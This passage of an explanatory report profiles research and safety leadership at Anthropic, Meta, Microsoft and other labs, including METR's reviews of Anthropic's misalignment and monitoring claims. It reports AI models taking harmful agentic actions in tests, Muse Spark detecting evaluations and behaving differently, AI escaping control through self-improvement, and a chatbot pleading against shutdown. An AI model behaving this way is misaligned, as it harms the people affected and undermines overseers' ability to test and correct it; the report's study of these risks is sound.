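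However, Kaplan has to judge the product of his own field of work. If the research goes well, it produces a stronger model, and he then has to consider whether that model is too dangerous to release. He also has money and control at stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Kaplan is one of the seven, and so is the chief executive, who has to approve each Risk Report with him.

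Anthropic has placed some checks on the post. The trust will generally elect a majority of the board. At least one board member receives any employee complaint about the officer's conduct, and at least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions. According to its policy history, Anthropic gave the trust power in April 2026 to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Most of these measures help other people notice a bad decision, but few let anyone block it beforehand. A separate safety officer with an independent veto would fill that gap better. Such an officer would have to rely on researchers for information, which is a drawback, but auditors in other industries work under the same limitation.

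### METR's reviews

METR has checked the results of this system twice. It reviewed Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. The report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states, among other claims, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It also states that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that the company doesn't know about. The report concludes that the overall risk of catastrophe was low as of July.

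In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to be dangerous, the reassurance weakens as Kaplan's researchers improve them.

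The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. Its feedback before publication led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of its methodology, but the conclusions stayed the same.

METR had much wider access to unpublished data for its second review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

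### AI that trains its successors

Automated research is also the danger Kaplan has discussed most. In December 2023 he spoke more generally, telling US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could start to arrive within a decade. In December 2025 he told the Guardian that people would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He called this the biggest decision yet, because nobody knows where such a process ends.

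The Responsible Scaling Policy tries to define when that point is near. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times, so doubling the speed would require a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in one year. Making each researcher twice as productive would not be enough, since progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

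By the autumn of 2026 there were signs of movement towards that point. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic's own test compares the current pace with the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, so the finding does not prove that the company has met it. Calvin, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, cites the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. If these numbers are roughly right, Kaplan's decision will probably come at the early end of his range, and a company could make much of that decision gradually, by handing AI one task after another.

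### The essay on pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Pachocki proposed a way to measure the pace. Each lab would adopt common limits, based partly on pre-training loss (often expressed as perplexity), and would not cross a limit until it could monitor and understand its models well enough.

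Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve, something labs rarely do. He wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and he considered how useful loss could be.

The essay also explains why labs are discussing loss when limits on compute look simpler. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates have usually been too high. This is awkward for regulators because laws such as California's SB 53 define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model can be among the best in the world and still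 fall below the threshold. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if finding a better algorithm takes many experiments.

Loss captures improvements in pre-training from both chips and ideas, and can reveal a change of pace that compute figures would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 OpenAI models for which Pachocki had published figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, so the jump may be smaller for other kinds of text.

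The main weakness of a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also summarises two of Kaplan's objections. A cap on pre-training would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could use the delay to find better training methods to apply once the cap lifted.

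Both objections are persuasive, and they suggest that loss should be one measure among several. Lorica would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether monitoring is improving. AI's share of the work is closer to what Kaplan fears than any loss curve, because a lab could stay under a limit on loss while its models took over the research.

Dario Amodei had meanwhile announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The pause will cost the company sales and keeps new capabilities away from people who might misuse them. It does less to reduce the danger described in Kaplan's essay, since an unreleased model can still help train its successor.

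## The equivalent posts at Meta, Microsoft and smaller developers

Meta and Microsoft each have an older research institute and a newer unit that builds frontier models. At both companies, the executive whose role is most like Mark Chen's runs the newer unit. Alexandr Wang does so at Meta as chief AI officer, and Mustafa Suleyman does so at Microsoft as chief executive of its Microsoft AI division. Both still held those posts in late 2026.

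### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in December 2013 to found FAIR, a laboratory that published its research openly. He stopped running the lab in 2018 and became chief AI scientist, with much influence but few staff. Joelle Pineau later led the lab. FAIR built the first Llama language model, released in February 2023, but that same month Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, set up a separate generative AI group, which took over later versions. FAIR had therefore begun to lose control of Meta's main models two years before Wang arrived.

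After Llama 4's lukewarm reception in April 2025, Zuckerberg called Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang sent him a long memo two days later. Its first principle was that a lab needs few people if they are good enough, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch. In June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. In a memo of 30 June, which Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, moved FAIR and the product teams into it, and made Wang Meta's first chief AI officer.

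Pineau had left in May and later joined the Canadian developer Cohere. On 25 July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist. Zhao was to set the research agenda, according to *Meta names Shengija Zhao as Chief Scientist of Superintelligence Labs* (2025).

A month later Wang divided the organisation into four groups. The most important was TBD Lab ("to be determined"), a small team that trains the largest models. Reports disagreed about who led it. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* named Wang, while The American Bazaar named Zhao and noted that Wang's email didn't mention Zhao reporting to him. According to Fortune, Zhao did report to Wang. A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, still described Wang as the lab's leader. Wang probably runs it as an executive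 and Zhao as a scientist. The firm evidence for Zhao's title is from 2025, so the title may have changed.

FAIR lost the most. Rob Fergus ran it day to day and LeCun stayed in charge of its long-term research, but Wang wanted it to be an "innovation engine" that fed its results to TBD Lab. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the generative AI group, also lost his organisation, and Notebookcheck reported that he now answered to Wang. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, many of them at FAIR, but none at TBD Lab. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

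### What Wang controls

Wang reports to Zuckerberg and has authority over nearly all of Meta's AI researchers, but he has less control over compute. In January 2026 Zuckerberg put a new group, Meta Compute, led by Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross, in charge of building data centres. Wang probably divides compute among his own labs, but Zuckerberg seems to decide how much they get in total, since he has said that most of the company's computing power should serve customers.

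Releases are better documented. On 8 April 2026, Meta published new safety rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the framework, the chief AI officer oversees all testing for catastrophic risks and supervises a Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries it out. Together they assign each model a risk level before safeguards are added, and that level determines which safeguards the model needs. One passage allows either of them to approve a release, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The officer must also give the director enough staff, money and compute for the work.

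Wang has a lot of power for one person, since he is responsible for building the models, judging their danger and managing the budget of the people who test them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has a similar double role, but Anthropic sends complaints about his conduct to a board member. Meta plans to send all internal reports to the chief AI officer, the director and an internal governance office, so Wang would receive any complaint about himself. Meta's board has only a general duty to oversee product and regulatory compliance.

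Wang is also under heavy financial pressure. He said on a podcast that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times in late 2025 to tell him that the next model had to work and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta now expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April, was the first model to go through the new process. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) noted that it was closed, unlike Llama, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. In a test of models acting as agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions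 47.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and zero for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Meta argued that its chatbot did not yet work as that kind of agent, but by September it was selling the public a personal agent, also called Muse.

Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of detecting that it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. Meta reported that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

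Meta's safety staffing has been less steady. In June 2026 it hired the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems, and one of them, Dawn Song, became vice president of AI research. The headline of Hale (2026), *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, gives her the closest title at Meta to chief research officer. In October Meta let the Virtue staff go, and a spokesman blamed clashing work styles, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). Song was probably among them, since *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean news report on the dismissals, lists her with the people hired in June.

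### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has argued for years that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He would replace them with world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. These models predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than every pixel, and a system can use them to plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

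One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. This argument has become less convincing because errors are not independent and reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, which is why longer reasoning tends to improve their answers.

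His argument about data is stronger. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total. He compared this with a language model trained on 10^13 tokens, or about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which is about a fiftieth as much. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the bytes are not equally informative. But the comparison helps explain why a model can pass law exams while robots still struggle with housework.

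In March 2025 LeCun said that scaling up language models would produce a system with a huge memory and good retrieval, but not one that could invent solutions to new problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. LeCun can fairly reply that such models also rely on reinforcement learning, and that mathematics suits them because proofs can be checked, but he was wrong about invention. His claim about understanding the physical world is still open, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to test it.

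LeCun is also the least worried of Meta's past and present research leaders. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to human existence was "complete B.S.", and he thinks engineers can build fixed limits into a system's goals.

### Wang on keeping humans in charge

Wang disagrees with LeCun about progress and danger. On 22 November 2026, in response to the Riemann proof, he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He said the remaining requirements were know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quote the post at length.

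Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with nobody limiting the process. He found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them in every field. He accused the AI industry of lazily treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

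Wang had raised this worry before he joined Meta. In March 2025, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They identified automated AI research as a main route to losing control, and proposed that states deter one another from racing towards it by threatening to sabotage a rival's project.

The implications for Meta are harder to judge. After a backlash, Wang gave two examples of restraint: Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg wanted most compute to go to customers rather than self-improving AI. It is unclear whether Meta delayed the model for safety reasons. The compute policy could matter more because it would leave less compute for automated research. But Meta earns its money from users, so it also has commercial reasons for the policy, and even a minority share of its compute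 is enormous. Wang has not said publicly what result would make him stop a training run. According to 전, Zuckerberg thinks developers should set their own pace without outside regulation, which leaves the decision with him and Wang.

Zhao has said very little in public about progress or risk. Zuckerberg credited him with a "new scaling paradigm". His work on reasoning models at OpenAI suggests his view of how far language models can go is closer to Wang's than to LeCun's.

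### Microsoft's two research organisations

Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, covers much of computer science and several other sciences. Peter Lee was its president at the end of 2025 and reported to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Microsoft Research started Phi, a family of small language models, but does not build the company's largest models.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, joined Microsoft in March 2024 from his start-up Inflection AI and reports to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Karén Simonyan came with him as chief scientist and reports to him. In August 2025 the division released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, on about 15,000 Nvidia chips.

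Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. After a new agreement removed that limit, Suleyman formed a superintelligence team with Simonyan as its chief scientist. In March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of the Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. The change made Suleyman's job much more like Chen's. It is unclear whether Lee and Simonyan still hold their posts.

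Scott said in 2023 that he controlled Microsoft's budget of AI chips and that it was a terrible job. It is unclear who controls the budget now, but Suleyman's researchers have to compete for chips with cloud customers, including OpenAI. Microsoft's rules for frontier models, published in February 2025, leave decisions on high-risk models to executive officers or their delegates. The Office of Responsible AI is part of the company's legal and policy side, under its president, Brad Smith, so at least some of the people who check Suleyman's models do not work for him. That is an advantage over Meta's arrangement, though these people are also further from the training runs.

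### Suleyman on superintelligence and AI welfare

Suleyman calls his aim "humanist superintelligence". In an essay of November 2025 he described systems that would far outperform people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but work within set limits and without full autonomy. He said nobody he had met could explain reassuringly how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

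That is a clearer promise than Wang's, but Suleyman has not said what evidence would trigger it. The limits he proposes could also drive customers to companies that don't adopt them, because a diagnostic system that can order its own tests and learn from the results is more useful than one that can't.

In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks in white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. That forecast is probably too early, since OpenAI's agents were still getting human help on more than half of their successful longer research tasks in autumn 2026.

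Lee has been more concerned with particular uses. He wrote *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023) with Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane after months of early access to GPT-4. The book describes a model that could reason impressively about a patient and then make a simple mistake, and Lee wanted clinicians to check its work.

Suleyman's most disputed views concern AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to protect. In August 2025 he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", systems that imitate consciousness so well that people campaign for their rights. He expected that developers could build such systems within two or three years using existing methods. He wanted companies to avoid making AI seem like a person, and called research on model welfare premature and dangerous. That November he told CNBC that only biological beings can be conscious and that researchers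 should not be working on the question.

Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a group that studies AI welfare, objected that people can worry about both users who form delusions about chatbots and the chatbots themselves. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that conscious AI is a realistic possibility in the near future and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. Suleyman's answer depends on consciousness requiring biology, which some neuroscientists believe and many philosophers reject. That dispute is unsettled, so his case for ending the research is weak. His advice on design is much better, because a chatbot that begs not to be switched off can manipulate people whether or not it feels anything.

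### The title elsewhere

None of the smaller developers or leading Chinese labs seems to use the title chief research officer. Chinese titles are also translated in different ways, so the English versions are not always reliable. The table shows who appeared to direct research at each lab as of the latest firm evidence.

| Developer | Who directs research | As of |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive | early 2026 |
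| Mistral | Guillaume Lample, chief scientist | end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | John Schulman, chief scientist | January 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, chief executive | end of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, chief executive | end of 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | end of 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud | early 2026 |
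| ByteDance (Seed) | Wu Yonghui, head of Seed | end of 2025 |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist | December 2025 |

At several of these labs, the founder does the research chief's job. When Sutskever became chief executive in July 2025, he said the technical staff would continue to report to him. Liang has a similar role at DeepSeek, where he is listed as an author on research papers.

xAI is the hardest to pin down. It became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, and by the end of March nearly all of the researchers and engineers who had founded it with him were gone. No source settles who now ranks its projects or divides its compute, though Musk can presumably overrule whoever does.

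Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, has also lost senior people. Barret Zoph, its first chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Soumith Chintala, formerly of Meta, replaced him. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already gone to Meta's TBD Lab, but Albergotti reported in September 2026 that Tulloch was leaving that lab.
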